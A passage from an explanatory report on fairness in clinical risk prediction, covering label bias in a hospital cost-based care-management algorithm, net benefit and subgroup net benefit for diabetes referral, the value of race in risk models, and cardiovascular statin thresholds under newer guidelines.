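| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

At the cut-off for automatic identification, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

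This is because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover does not explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, such as transport and work, as well as discrimination and lower trust in the health system. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

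A score that predicts cost accurately will then mismeasure illness. Suppose that each chronic condition costs $2,000 a year in White patients and $1,500 in Black patients. If the score correctly predicts a cost of $6,000, a White patient has three conditions and a Black patient has four. More generally, if the cost per condition is c_A in group A and c_B in group B, patients with a score of r have r/c_A conditions in group A and r/c_B in group B. The score can be calibrated for cost in both groups, but the same score corresponds to the same number of conditions only if c_A = c_B. Leaving race out of the predictors does not help, because the problem comes from using cost as the outcome.

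### Who the programme missed

To estimate how many Black patients the hospital overlooked, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th-percentile cut-off with sicker Black patients below it. They continued until the Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill, which raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

No real algorithm is likely to reach the second figure, because the swaps used the illnesses patients actually had, whereas an algorithm has to predict them. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, each to predict a different outcome, and these give a better idea of what a hospital could achieve. Avoidable costs here are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

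| Outcome the algorithm predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black share of its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the outcome from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share. It also made the algorithm somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, which matters if the programme exists to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that total cost was a reasonable choice for that purpose, and it was also the industry's usual one. However, they point out that these programmes don't reduce every kind of cost. They mainly prevent sudden deterioration that leads to very expensive care, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up. Even a hospital that cared only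 about money would therefore do better to predict avoidable costs than total costs, and this would also select more Black patients.

The doctors did little to correct the selection. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from drawing the same number of patients at random from each percentile of the score. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors redressed a small part of the bias, but they report a P value of 0.83 for this difference, so it is no real evidence that doctors redressed any of it. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each percentile would have given 26.9%, so the hospital's data contained useful information that the selection did not use. These comparisons are rough because the simulations ignore the programme's eligibility rules. Still, a doctor who considers one patient at a time has little chance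 of noticing that equal scores mean different levels of illness in two groups.

### When the record cannot be the reference

A recorded outcome is a good reference for comparing groups if equally ill patients from different groups are equally likely to have it on record. Cost does not meet this condition because it depends on access to care as well as illness.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable, well-measured outcome. That is plausible if the check pools all patients, since sicker patients do cost more on average. But comparing cost with illness separately for Black and White patients is also a fairly ordinary check, and it reveals the problem.

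Chronic conditions are a better reference than cost, but an imperfect one. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year, against 4.94 for White patients), so doctors may have had fewer chances to diagnose them. If so, the true gap in illness is larger than the recorded one. The laboratory results are reassuring because they do not depend on a doctor's diagnosis, although patients still have to see someone to get tested.

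Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, classify fairness measures by whether they take the recorded outcomes as given. A measure is bias-preserving if a classifier that reproduces every recorded outcome without error is certain to satisfy it, and bias-transforming otherwise. Equal opportunity and calibration are bias-preserving, since a classifier that makes no errors makes none in any group. Statistical parity is bias-transforming, because even such a classifier can fail it. They count 13 of the 20 measures in a 2018 review as bias-preserving, two of them only if perfect prediction is possible without using the protected attribute.

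For the care programme, a perfect classifier would flag exactly the patients whose care turned out to cost the most. Its true-positive rate for high cost would be 100% and its false-positive rate would be zero among both Black and White patients. It would satisfy every bias-preserving measure and still leave out Black patients who were as ill as the White patients it selected.

Yet Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by checking calibration, which is on the list of bias-preserving measures. This worked because they checked the score against illness as well as cost. A bias-preserving measure preserves only the bias in the outcome used to compute it, so it can be enough to replace a misleading outcome rather than give up outcome-based measures.

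Wachter and colleagues put more weight on changing the measure. They read European Union non-discrimination law as aiming to improve the actual position of disadvantaged groups, not only to apply the same rules to everyone. They recommend bias-transforming measures for decisions about people, and argue that an organisation that uses a bias-preserving measure where inequality is known to exist may have to justify the result in court. They also recognise that bias-transforming measures can do harm. For example, a bank that enforced equal lending rates could lend to people who can't repay, and so leave a disadvantaged group worse off. They think the choice of measure matters less when someone is only investigating a system than when the measure determines actual decisions.

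### Would an outcome-free measure have found it?

Matos and colleagues suggest that the developers might have discovered the problem earlier if they had used an outcome-free measure. The published figures are enough to test this for the two simplest such measures.

A check for mean score parity would have raised little concern. The average score was at the 50th percentile for White patients and the 52nd for Black patients. The gap would have been larger in dollars, because the score was roughly calibrated for cost and Black patients' care cost 12% more on average ($8,442 against $7,540). Either way, Black patients had the higher average, which does not look like a bias against them.

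The averages were close because two large differences nearly cancelled out. Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions (1.90 against 1.20), which raised their scores, but the health system spent less on each of their conditions, which lowered their scores. Suppose White patients have three conditions on average and Black patients have four, at the earlier example's costs of $2,000 and $1,500 per condition. Both groups then have an average score of $6,000, so mean score parity holds exactly, but only because the spending is unequal.

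Statistical parity at the 97th percentile would have failed, but in the wrong direction. If the cut-off selects 3% of the sample, the Black share of those selected can be converted into flag rates:

| Selection at the 97th percentile | Black share of those selected | Flag rate, Black | Flag rate, White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | 17.7% | 4.5% | 2.8% |
| Equal flag rates | 11.9% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
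| Simulated swaps | 46.5% | 11.7% | 1.8% |

The algorithm flagged Black patients about 1.6 times as often as White patients. An evaluator who wanted equal flag rates would have concluded that it favoured Black patients. Equalising the rates would have cut Black patients' share of the selected group by a third. Selecting patients by how ill they were would have widened the gap in flag rates from less than two percentage points to about ten.

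In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) regards fairness measures as at best diagnostics that can alert us to discrimination in the wider system, never as constraints to satisfy. On this view, any gap should prompt an investigation, whichever way it points. But an investigator would quickly have found an innocent explanation for this gap, that Black patients had higher costs, and might well have stopped there.

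The suggestion also fits badly with Matos and colleagues' own guidance, which limits both measures to groups with the same risk. Black patients in this hospital had greater needs, so equal scores and equal flag rates were the wrong targets.

Conditional statistical parity does better if the legitimate factor is illness. Equally ill Black patients had lower costs, and the score followed cost closely, so the algorithm almost certainly flagged them less often than equally ill White patients. The measure would then have correctly shown a disadvantage to Black patients. But if the evaluator had chosen past spending as the legitimate factor, which would have seemed natural for a programme meant to save money, Black and White patients with similar spending would probably have had similar flag rates, and the algorithm would have passed. Detecting the problem therefore requires data on illness, and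 an evaluator who has those data can also compare them with the scores directly, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

### What has changed since 2019

After their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients in this national dataset had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients, so the result is unlikely to be peculiar to one hospital. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried predicting a combination of health and cost, with the same predictors and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. They tested this change on existing data, and in 2019 they only hoped to include such improvements in a later version.

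New York's regulators called on Optum, the manufacturer, to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study's claims, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. NCQA, a US health-care quality organisation, reports in *Dissecting Algorithmic Bias*, its summary of a talk by Obermeyer, that he and partners at the University of Chicago later produced a playbook on algorithmic bias.

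Researchers now usually call the problem label bias, where the label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) developed a formal framework for it and tested the framework on a synthetic version of the hospital data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) used the same case to test AEquity, a tool meant to help developers choose the least biased outcome before they build a model. It compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions in a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. Developers can make such a comparison only if they have recorded more than one outcome.

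*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that label bias can also make extra predictors harmful. Its main example concerns arrests and crime, but the same reasoning applies to spending and illness. Suppose two patients have the same past spending, but one lives next door to a specialist clinic. That patient can see specialists easily, so they probably reached the same spending with less illness, and they will probably also spend more next year. Adding distance from a clinic to the model would therefore improve its predictions of cost but raise the healthier patient's score.

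Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved a general condition for this. If, among people who are alike on all the other predictors, the extra predictor is correlated positively with the recorded outcome but negatively with the true one, or the reverse, then leaving it out reduces the average squared error for the true outcome. The proof assumes that the prediction is linear in the extra predictor. The harder requirement in practice is knowing the sign of the correlation with the true outcome. Nobody has recorded that outcome, so finding the sign usually means relying on assumptions about how the records came about.

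Even a perfect measure of illness would not test the assumption that the sickest patients gain the most from the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems rely on this assumption because estimating each patient's benefit is a difficult causal problem. Narayanan illustrates how it can fail with two students at risk of dropping out of college, one because of academic trouble and the other because of a plan to start a company. Only the first is likely to gain much from academic help. Similarly, a patient with five well-controlled conditions may gain less from a dedicated nurse than a patient with two uncontrolled ones.

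## Referral for diabetes prevention: measuring the benefit of a threshold in each group

Programmes that help people change their diet and exercise more can prevent type 2 diabetes, and doctors can use a risk score to decide whom to refer. The American hospital set the cut-offs for its care-management programme at percentiles of predicted cost. A diabetes clinic can instead choose its threshold by weighing the benefit of referring someone who would develop diabetes against the burden of referring someone who would not. Net benefit applies the same weighting to the resulting referrals, so it measures how much good the threshold does in each group of patients.

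### From a threshold to net benefit

If acting helps a patient with the outcome by B and harms a patient without it by H, the right threshold t satisfies H/B = t/(1 − t), as in the ovarian tumour example. Add up the benefits to the true positives, subtract the harms to the false positives, and divide by B and by the number of patients n. This gives

NB(t) = TP/n − [t/(1 − t)] × FP/n.

Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient. At a 15% threshold, 17 needless referrals (false positives) cancel out three useful ones (true positives), and at 20%, four cancel out one. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero. The highest possible value is the base rate, which a model reaches only if it flags everyone with the outcome and nobody else.

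Groups A and B, the two imaginary groups of 100 patients with equal average scores, have quite different net benefits at a 20% threshold:

| At a 20% threshold | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 12.5 | 6 |
| False positives | 37.5 | 4 |
| True positives minus a quarter of the false positives | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| Net benefit per patient | 0.031 | 0.050 |
| True-positive rate | 83% | 40% |

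Group B gets more benefit from the model, although its true-positive rate is less than half of group A's. To see why, take one flagged patient with a true risk of p. On average, flagging this patient adds p true positives and 1 − p false positives, so it contributes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

A patient exactly at the threshold contributes nothing to the net benefit. Each flagged patient in group A has a 25% risk and contributes 0.0625, while each flagged patient in group B has a 60% risk and contributes 0.5. The ten flagged patients in group B therefore contribute more in total (5) than the fifty in group A (about 3.1). The nine people with the outcome whom the model misses in group B are among 90 patients who each have a 10% risk. Flagging all 90 would add nine true positives and 81 false positives, a net loss equivalent to about 11 true positives.

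The comparison depends on the threshold. At 8%, net benefit is 0.092 in group A and 0.076 in group B. If clinicians' thresholds vary, researchers plot a decision curve, which shows net benefit over the plausible range.

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, connects net benefit with calibration. Averaging the contribution above over all flagged patients gives

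NB(t) = flag rate × (observed rate among flagged patients − t)/(1 − t).

A model therefore does better than treating nobody exactly when the share of flagged patients who have the outcome is above t, and better than treating everybody exactly when the share among unflagged patients is below t. A calibrated model meets both conditions on average. If the scores are too high, low-risk patients cross the threshold and can lower the share among flagged patients to below t. If the scores are too low, high-risk patients stay below the threshold and can raise the share among unflagged patients to above t.

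Both failures can affect one group while the model looks fine overall. In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) point out that a miscalibrated model can leave a group worse off than if nobody had used the model. They also suggest adjusting the threshold when some miscalibration seems likely. At a 5% threshold, a missed case is much worse than a needless treatment, so treating a patient with a score of 4% may be safer if that score could easily be slightly wrong.

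Pall, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction*, tested a model on survey data from about 1.3 million US adults and found that it overestimated risk. Its net benefit was negative at thresholds above 18%. The tenth of people with the highest scores all scored above 50%, but only 40% to 45% of them had diabetes.

### Error rates that improve when the scores get worse

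Van Calster and colleagues object that error rates at a single threshold are improper measures, which means an incorrect model can do better on them than the correct one. A measure is strictly proper if every incorrect model does worse on average than the correct one, and semi-proper if some incorrect models can tie with it but none can beat it. The Brier score is strictly proper and net benefit is semi-proper.

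Suppose a developer wants groups A and B to have equal true-positive rates at the 20% threshold, and raises the scores of 65 group B patients from 10% to 25%. Another developer wants better accuracy (the share of patients the model classifies correctly) in group A, and gives everyone in that group a score of 10%.

| | Flagged | True-positive rate | Accuracy | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, correct scores | 50 | 83% | 60% | 0.031 |
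| Group A, everyone scored 10% | 0 | 0% | 85% | 0 |
| Group B, correct scores | 10 | 40% | 87% | 0.050 |
| Group B, 65 scores raised | 75 | 83% | 35% | −0.031 |

The false scores in group B satisfy equal opportunity exactly, but the group would now be better off if the hospital flagged nobody in it. In group A, accuracy rises from 60% to 85% because the model no longer flags anyone. Accuracy weights a false positive and a missed case equally, whereas a 20% threshold implies that a missed case is four times as bad.

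Van Calster and colleagues found the same thing with real data. In their test data, 23% more tumours were malignant than the ovarian tumour model ADNEX predicted. When they corrected the scores, the strictly proper measures improved, but accuracy and several other summaries of the classifications got clearly worse. F1, which combines the true-positive rate with the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, was among those that got worse. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* gives an example from cancer detection in which F1 was highest for a test with greater specificity, while net benefit was highest for the test that missed the fewest cancers.

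This is a strong argument against choosing or adjusting a model by its error rates, but a weaker one against reporting them. The hospital should know that the true-positive rate in group B is 40%, even if raising it by flagging more patients would do harm.

Net benefit has the same problem when the aim is to make it equal across groups. A hospital could close the gap between groups A and B by withholding the intervention from some high-risk patients in group B. Properness guarantees that correct scores maximise net benefit within a group, but not that they minimise the difference between groups. Raising the lowest net benefit is therefore a safer aim than equalising the two. Because net benefit is only semi-proper, it is also the same whether group B's top scores are 60%, as they should be, or 21%. Both scores lead to the same recommendation, but a patient who read the 21% score would be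 badly misled.

### When one group has more diabetes

Groups A and B have the same base rate, which makes their net benefits easy to compare. If 6% of one group and 2% of another will develop diabetes, the highest possible net benefit is 0.06 in the first and 0.02 in the second. Some researchers therefore divide net benefit by the base rate, which makes the maximum 1 in every group. Van Calster and colleagues report that decision scientists object to this, because how common a disease is affects how much good a model can do.

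Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, see a different problem. A policy of referring nobody has a net benefit of zero in every group, although it does most harm where diabetes is most common. They trace this to a term that the usual formula leaves out. Let a, b, c and d be the values of a true positive, false positive, false negative and true negative, and let π be the base rate. At the right threshold, the average value per person is

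d − (d − c)π + (a − c) × NB.

The part before NB is the same for every model, so researchers who compare models can ignore it. But it differs between groups, because π does. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues restore it and set d = 1 and c = 0, which gives the subgroup net benefit:

sNB = 1 − π + λ × NB, where λ = (a − c)/(d − c).

Having the outcome causes a loss, and the treatment weight λ is the share of that loss that treatment recovers. It is 1 for a complete cure and 0 for a treatment with no effect. A group scores 1 if nobody in it has the outcome, and 0 if everybody has it and nobody gets treatment.

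They used data from 477,558 people aged 40 to 70 in UK Biobank, a large British health study, to develop three models of the risk of type 2 diabetes within five years. The first was a logistic regression without ethnicity as a predictor, and the second added ethnicity. The third combined separate regressions for each ethnic group, which also learned from similar people in other groups. The referral threshold was 15%, based on how British clinicians use an existing diabetes score. The treatment weight was 0.58, because one prevention programme had reported a 58% reduction in new cases.

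| Per 10,000 people | Developed diabetes | Subgroup net benefit, nobody referred | Subgroup net benefit, model with ethnicity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 620 | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |
| Black | 428 | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| White | 199 | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |

A gain of 55 is worth as much as preventing 55 cases of diabetes per 10,000 people, after subtracting the harm of needless referrals. Leaving ethnicity out of the model lowered the gain for Asian participants by 32 (95% interval 16 to 49), to about 23. The model without ethnicity underestimated risk in both Asian and Black participants. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues conclude that including ethnicity benefited both groups, though they give a figure only for Asian participants. White participants had little to gain from any change because they made up 94% of the data, so even a model that ignored ethnicity would have been fitted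 mostly to their data. The third model did about as well as the regression with ethnicity.

The gap between White and Asian participants fell from 421 to 373. Most of it remains because diabetes was three times as common among Asian participants, a difference that no referral policy of this kind could change much. A reader who looked only at the levels might blame the model for a gap that existed before it.

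The gains avoid this confusion because subtracting the score for referring nobody cancels 1 − π and leaves λ × NB, ordinary net benefit times the treatment weight. The restored term shows which group is worst off to begin with, but because it cancels, it doesn't affect whether the model helps a group. A larger base rate only partly explains why Asian participants gained most, since their gain was also the largest as a share of the cases in each group, at about 9%, compared with about 6% for Black and 4% for White participants.

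A smaller gap is not always an improvement. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also tried referring a random 5% of people, which narrowed the gap between White and Asian participants by 25 but left both groups worse off. Their formula gives a reduction of 14 with a weight of 0.58 and 25 with a weight of 1, so the reported figure may leave out the weight. If the results for the models also leave it out, the gains in the table should be about 40% smaller, though their order would not change.

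### Large differences in risk, few different decisions

The 32 points that Asian participants lost are one estimate of the harm from leaving out ethnicity. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, are more doubtful that such losses are large. They examine how much a change in the model affects the calibration of the scores, how many decisions change as a result, and how much those decisions matter to patients.

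They started from three American models that use race and ethnicity. To remove race, they calculated each person's risk as though the person belonged to each racial or ethnic group in turn. They then averaged the results, weighting each group by how common it was among people with the same other risk factors. The new scores were badly miscalibrated for some groups. For example, they underestimated the risks of cardiovascular disease and lung cancer for Black people. But few recommendations changed:

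| | Threshold | Same recommendation from both models | Net benefit without race, per 10,000 | Extra net benefit with race, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease (statins) | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer (preventive drugs) | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer (CT screening) | 2.0% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

No racial or ethnic group gained more than 17 per 10,000 for any of the diseases, for two reasons. First, changing a score alters the recommendation only if the score crosses the threshold, and most people's scores are too far from the threshold to cross it. Second, people whose scores do cross usually have risks near the threshold, where (p − t)/(1 − t) is close to zero and it makes little difference whether they get the intervention.

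*Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study, shows how to calculate the benefit. It used survey data from about 18,000 US adults and a screening threshold of about 1.5% risk. Among Asian adults to whom a model without race gave a 1% risk, about 2% had diabetes. Yet adding race to the model left the recommendation unchanged for 84% of Asian adults, 93% of White adults, 96% of Hispanic adults and 97% of Black adults. In the study, finding a case of diabetes is worth 70 times the cost of a screening test, so the net benefit of screening a person with a 2% risk is 70 × 0.02 − 1 = 0.4 times the cost of a test. If a test costs $100 in money and time, a wrong recommendation not to screen loses this person $40. The gain from using race averaged just under $8 per Asian adult, counting those whose recommendation didn't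 change.

In units of true positives, that is about 11 per 10,000 people. Dividing the British loss of 32 by the treatment weight gives 55 in the same units. The threshold is one likely reason for the difference. Suppose a model estimates a person's risk as 1% when it is really 2%, and the threshold is 1.5%. The person misses screening, a loss of 0.005 of a true positive. If the model estimates a 20% risk as 10% and the threshold is 15%, the loss is 0.06, more than ten times as much. The range of risks that counts as "near the threshold" is much wider when the threshold is high, so the American results for thresholds of a few percent may not carry over to a 15% threshold.

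The 2025 results also depend on Coots and colleagues' assumption that the models with race were correct, which meant that removing race could only do harm. But a model newly trained without race could have used other predictors to make up for some of the lost information. Coots and colleagues also warn that adding race can worsen label bias.

Even a small gain of two per 10,000 people adds up to 10,000 in a population of 50 million. But Coots and colleagues argue that when a doctor and patient decide together, the benefit may be too small to outweigh good reasons for leaving race out, such as the risk of stigmatising people or encouraging the view that race is biological.

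That conclusion applies to decisions based on the risk estimates, but not to the accuracy of the estimates themselves. If a model gives an Asian patient a risk of 1% instead of 2% and the recommendation stays the same, net benefit is unchanged. Net benefit therefore suits a referral rule well, but if patients also see their scores, the clinic needs to check calibration in each group.

The conclusion also changes when there are too few places for everyone who would benefit. Capacity then sets the cut-off, which can be far above the threshold at which treatment becomes worthwhile. Coots and colleagues imagine that only people with a cardiovascular risk above 12%, the riskiest quarter, could have statins. Using race would then raise the net benefit for Black patients by about 80 per 10,000, from 533. A person with a 14% risk who misses out because of a low score loses much more than someone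 with a risk just above 7.5% would.

*Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*, by Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, also treats shared decisions and rationing separately. Their panel of 14 experts agreed that a model for shared decisions may include race if its effect on the prediction is statistically robust, clinically meaningful and not available from other facts about the patient. For rationing, they add that the most accurate model may produce the most total benefit without distributing it fairly.

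### One weight for everyone, and a total that hides who pays

Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary if the threshold t does not reflect the real harms and benefits of the action, and these may differ between groups. Suppose the diabetes programme worked half as well in one group because its dietary advice did not suit what people there ate. The harm of a referral relative to its benefit would double for that group, which would raise the right threshold from 15% to 26%. A single 15% threshold would then refer many people in the group who would gain too little to justify the effort.

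Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues' formula allows for this, since each group can have its own threshold and treatment weight. They reply that reasonable values are fairly easy to choose and that researchers can try a range. The British analysis nevertheless used the same threshold and weight for every ethnic group, so it assumes that the programme works equally well for all. Separate thresholds would also lead the clinic to refer fewer people from the group that the programme serves badly, when it would often be better to change the dietary advice.

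Net benefit also combines benefits and harms that fall on different people. At a 20% threshold, 12 true positives with 36 false positives have the same net benefit as four true positives with four false positives. The first policy helps three times as many sick people as the second but burdens nine times as many healthy people. Publishing the numbers of true and false positives next to each group's net benefit would show this difference.

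The same can happen between groups when capacity is limited. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues' other example is a model used to select people for lung cancer screening, with a threshold of 1.5% and a treatment weight of 0.20. Without a limit on scans, the model flagged just under 5% of people, and every deprivation quintile benefited. A health service that can use the best model and threshold for each group does not have to choose between total benefit and the benefit to the worst-off group.

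When the number of scans is limited, more scans for the most deprived fifth mean fewer for everyone else. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues capped screening at 3% of people and compared the thresholds that most benefited the whole population with those that most benefited the most deprived fifth. Switching from the first set to the second raised net benefit in the most deprived fifth by 4.2 per 10,000 and lowered overall net benefit by 0.8 per 10,000. Because the overall figure is an average that includes the gain to the most deprived fifth, it understates the loss to the other four-fifths, which must have been about 2 per 10,000.

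## Cardiovascular risk: a score discussed with the patient and cut at guideline thresholds

A doctor estimates that a 55-year-old woman has a 6% risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years, and they discuss what that means for her. American guidelines also tie treatments to fixed levels of risk, and 6% falls in a range where they recommend a statin, a drug that lowers LDL cholesterol (the kind that builds up in arteries). An error in the estimate misinforms the patient whatever her level of risk, but it changes the recommendation only if it moves her across a threshold.

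### From 7.5% and 20% to 3%, 5% and 10%

The 2019 US guideline on preventing cardiovascular disease used the Pooled Cohort Equations, separate formulas for Black women, White women, Black men and White men. Doctors considered a moderate- or high-intensity statin for patients with a risk of 7.5% to 20%, and a high-intensity statin above 20%. According to Foryciarz and colleagues (2022), the 20% level first appeared in the 2018 cholesterol guideline.

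These levels are no longer current. The *2026 ACC/AHA Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (Blumenthal, Morris and colleagues, 2026) recommends the PREVENT equations instead for adults aged 30 to 79 who have no cardiovascular disease and an LDL cholesterol between 70 and 189 mg/dL. The last column of the table converts the lower limit of each category to its equivalent under the older equations. The conversion relies on Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), a pocket version of the guideline, which puts PREVENT estimates 40% to 50% below the older ones for the same patient.

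| Ten-year risk by PREVENT | Category | Statin | Start of category on the older equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | Low | Only in special cases | – |
| 3% to under 5% | Borderline | Reasonable after discussion | 5–6% |
| 5% to under 10% | Intermediate | Recommended, at least moderate intensity | 8–10% |
| 10% or more | High | Recommended, high intensity | 17–20% |

So the new thresholds are lower mainly because the scores are lower. Guideline Central gives two reasons for starting at 3%: about as many American adults have a PREVENT risk of at least 3% as had a risk of at least 5% on the older equations, and in trials the benefits of statins outweighed the harms in people with a ten-year risk of 3% or more.

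For blood pressure treatment, the threshold is a PREVENT risk of 7.5%. Below it, the American College of Cardiology's *High Blood Pressure Focus of New ACC/AHA Guideline* (2025) advises medication for adults with a blood pressure of 130/80 or higher only if three to six months of lifestyle changes fail. The old statin threshold was also 7.5%, but it used different risk equations, so it selected different people.

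None of these levels is meant to settle the treatment decision alone. Khan and Eaton describe three steps in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*: calculate the risk, personalise it with facts the equations leave out, such as family history or pre-eclampsia, and, if the decision is still uncertain, reclassify the patient with a scan for calcium in the heart's arteries. An intermediate-risk patient whose scan finds no calcium, and who would rather avoid drugs, can often put off treatment and repeat the scan in three to seven years.

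### An error of a third

Suppose PREVENT is accurate in one group and overstates risk by a third in another. A patient in the second group who scores 5% has a true risk of 3.75%.

| True risk | Accurate score | Score a third too high | Effect on the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1.5% (low) | 2% (low) | None |
| 3.75% | 3.75% (borderline) | 5% (intermediate) | Statin recommended instead of discussed |
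| 6% | 6% (intermediate) | 8% (intermediate) | Little or none |
| 9% | 9% (intermediate) | 12% (high) | High-intensity statin for certain |
| 15% | 15% (high) | 20% (high) | None |

The largest absolute error, at the bottom of the table, does not change the treatment, although it could frighten the patient. The error at a true risk of 3.75% matters most to the decision. Because of it, the clinic applies the same threshold to all scores but starts treating one group at a true risk of 5% and the other at 3.75%.

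The net loss from this error depends on the treatment. If a statin prevents a quarter of heart attacks and strokes, and 5% is the right threshold, then the harm of treating 1,000 people is equivalent to the 12.5 events the statin would prevent at that risk. Treating 1,000 people with a true risk of 3.75% prevents about 9.4 events, a net loss equivalent to roughly three events. This loss is small but grows quickly with the error, because a larger error moves more people across the threshold, including some whose true risk is further from it.

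The older equations made bigger errors than this in some places. Zhang, An and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-enhancing factors and social determinants of health in risk assessment*, compared their predictions with ten years of events in two cohort studies (13,863 people) and in a Californian health system, Kaiser Permanente (307,931 people). If the average overestimate in each group also applied at the threshold, doctors who followed the 7.5% level were treating people at these true risks:

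| | Overestimate | True risk at a score of 7.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort studies, White women | 22% | 6.1% |
| Cohort studies, Black men | 48% | 5.1% |
| Kaiser Permanente, White women | 68% | 4.5% |
| Kaiser Permanente, Black men | 125% | 3.3% |

Zhang and colleagues then recalibrated the equations for each group. The concordance index, which measures ranking, stayed the same, so a hospital that compared only ranking between groups would have missed both the miscalibration and its correction. Under the 2026 guideline, a statin is still worthwhile at a risk of 3.3%, so the overestimates may have done less harm through treatment than the old threshold implies. But doctors would still have told many patients that their risk was about twice what it was.

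The number of people in a group who are wrongly put above the threshold depends on how many are slightly below it, as well as on the size of the overestimate. A group whose scores are only moderately too high can therefore still have many needless recommendations. *Estimation of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Among Patients in the Veterans Affairs Health Care System* counted US veterans whose five-year risk was at least 3.75% (half of 7.5% over ten years) under the older equations but below 3.75% under a model fitted to the veterans' own data. They made up 18.6% of White men, 13.6% of Black men, 5.2% of Black women and 3.9% of White women.

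Ordinary recalibration may be enough to fix this. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* tested whether it was worth prioritizing accuracy near the 7.5% threshold when recalibrating the older equations for 4,830 people in a multi-ethnic cohort. Standard recalibration across all levels of risk already brought net benefit close to its maximum. But that result is for the whole cohort, and recalibration that works on average can still leave one group's scores wrong at the threshold.

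### Training a model for parity

Developers can also try to make a model fair while training it. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, tested whether this helps patients. They used US insurance claims for 5.8 million people aged 40 to 75 with no history of cardiovascular disease or statin prescriptions. The outcome was a heart attack, stroke or death from coronary heart disease within ten years. Its estimated frequency ranged from 8.3% in Asian people to 13.6% in Black people, and was about 25% in people with chronic kidney disease.

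For about 82% of these people, the ten-year outcome is unknown, because they left the insurer, died of something else or started a statin first. Pfohl and colleagues gave extra weight to people with known outcomes who resembled those who had dropped out. This works if people with matching records have the same risk, whether or not their outcomes are known. That is a strong assumption here, since a doctor may start a statin for a reason the claims don't record.

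They compared six training methods:

- The standard method fits one model to everyone and minimises the average prediction error.
- A second method fits a separate model to each group.
- Two parity methods minimise the average error plus a penalty, λ × Σ(g_k − g)², where g_k is the model's performance in group k and g is its performance overall. One version measures performance by AUROC and the other by log loss, a measure of error that punishes confident wrong predictions heavily.
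- Two worst-group methods keep shifting weight towards whichever group the model currently serves worst, again by AUROC or log loss. At each step, they multiply a group's weight by exp(η × its error) and rescale the weights to add up to 1. If η is 1 and one group's error is 0.1 higher than another's, its weight grows by about 10% relative to the other's at every step.

Pfohl and colleagues defined the groups by race and ethnicity, sex, combinations of these, and illnesses such as diabetes. They then calculated each group's net benefit at thresholds of 7.5% and 20%, assuming that a statin lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion.

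The standard method usually gave the best AUROC in every group. Separate models came close in the larger groups. The parity and worst-group methods never improved a group's AUROC and typically made it substantially worse, although some improved calibration for some groups. No method consistently gave more net benefit than the standard one, though separate models and the worst-group method based on AUROC gave slightly more in a few cases.

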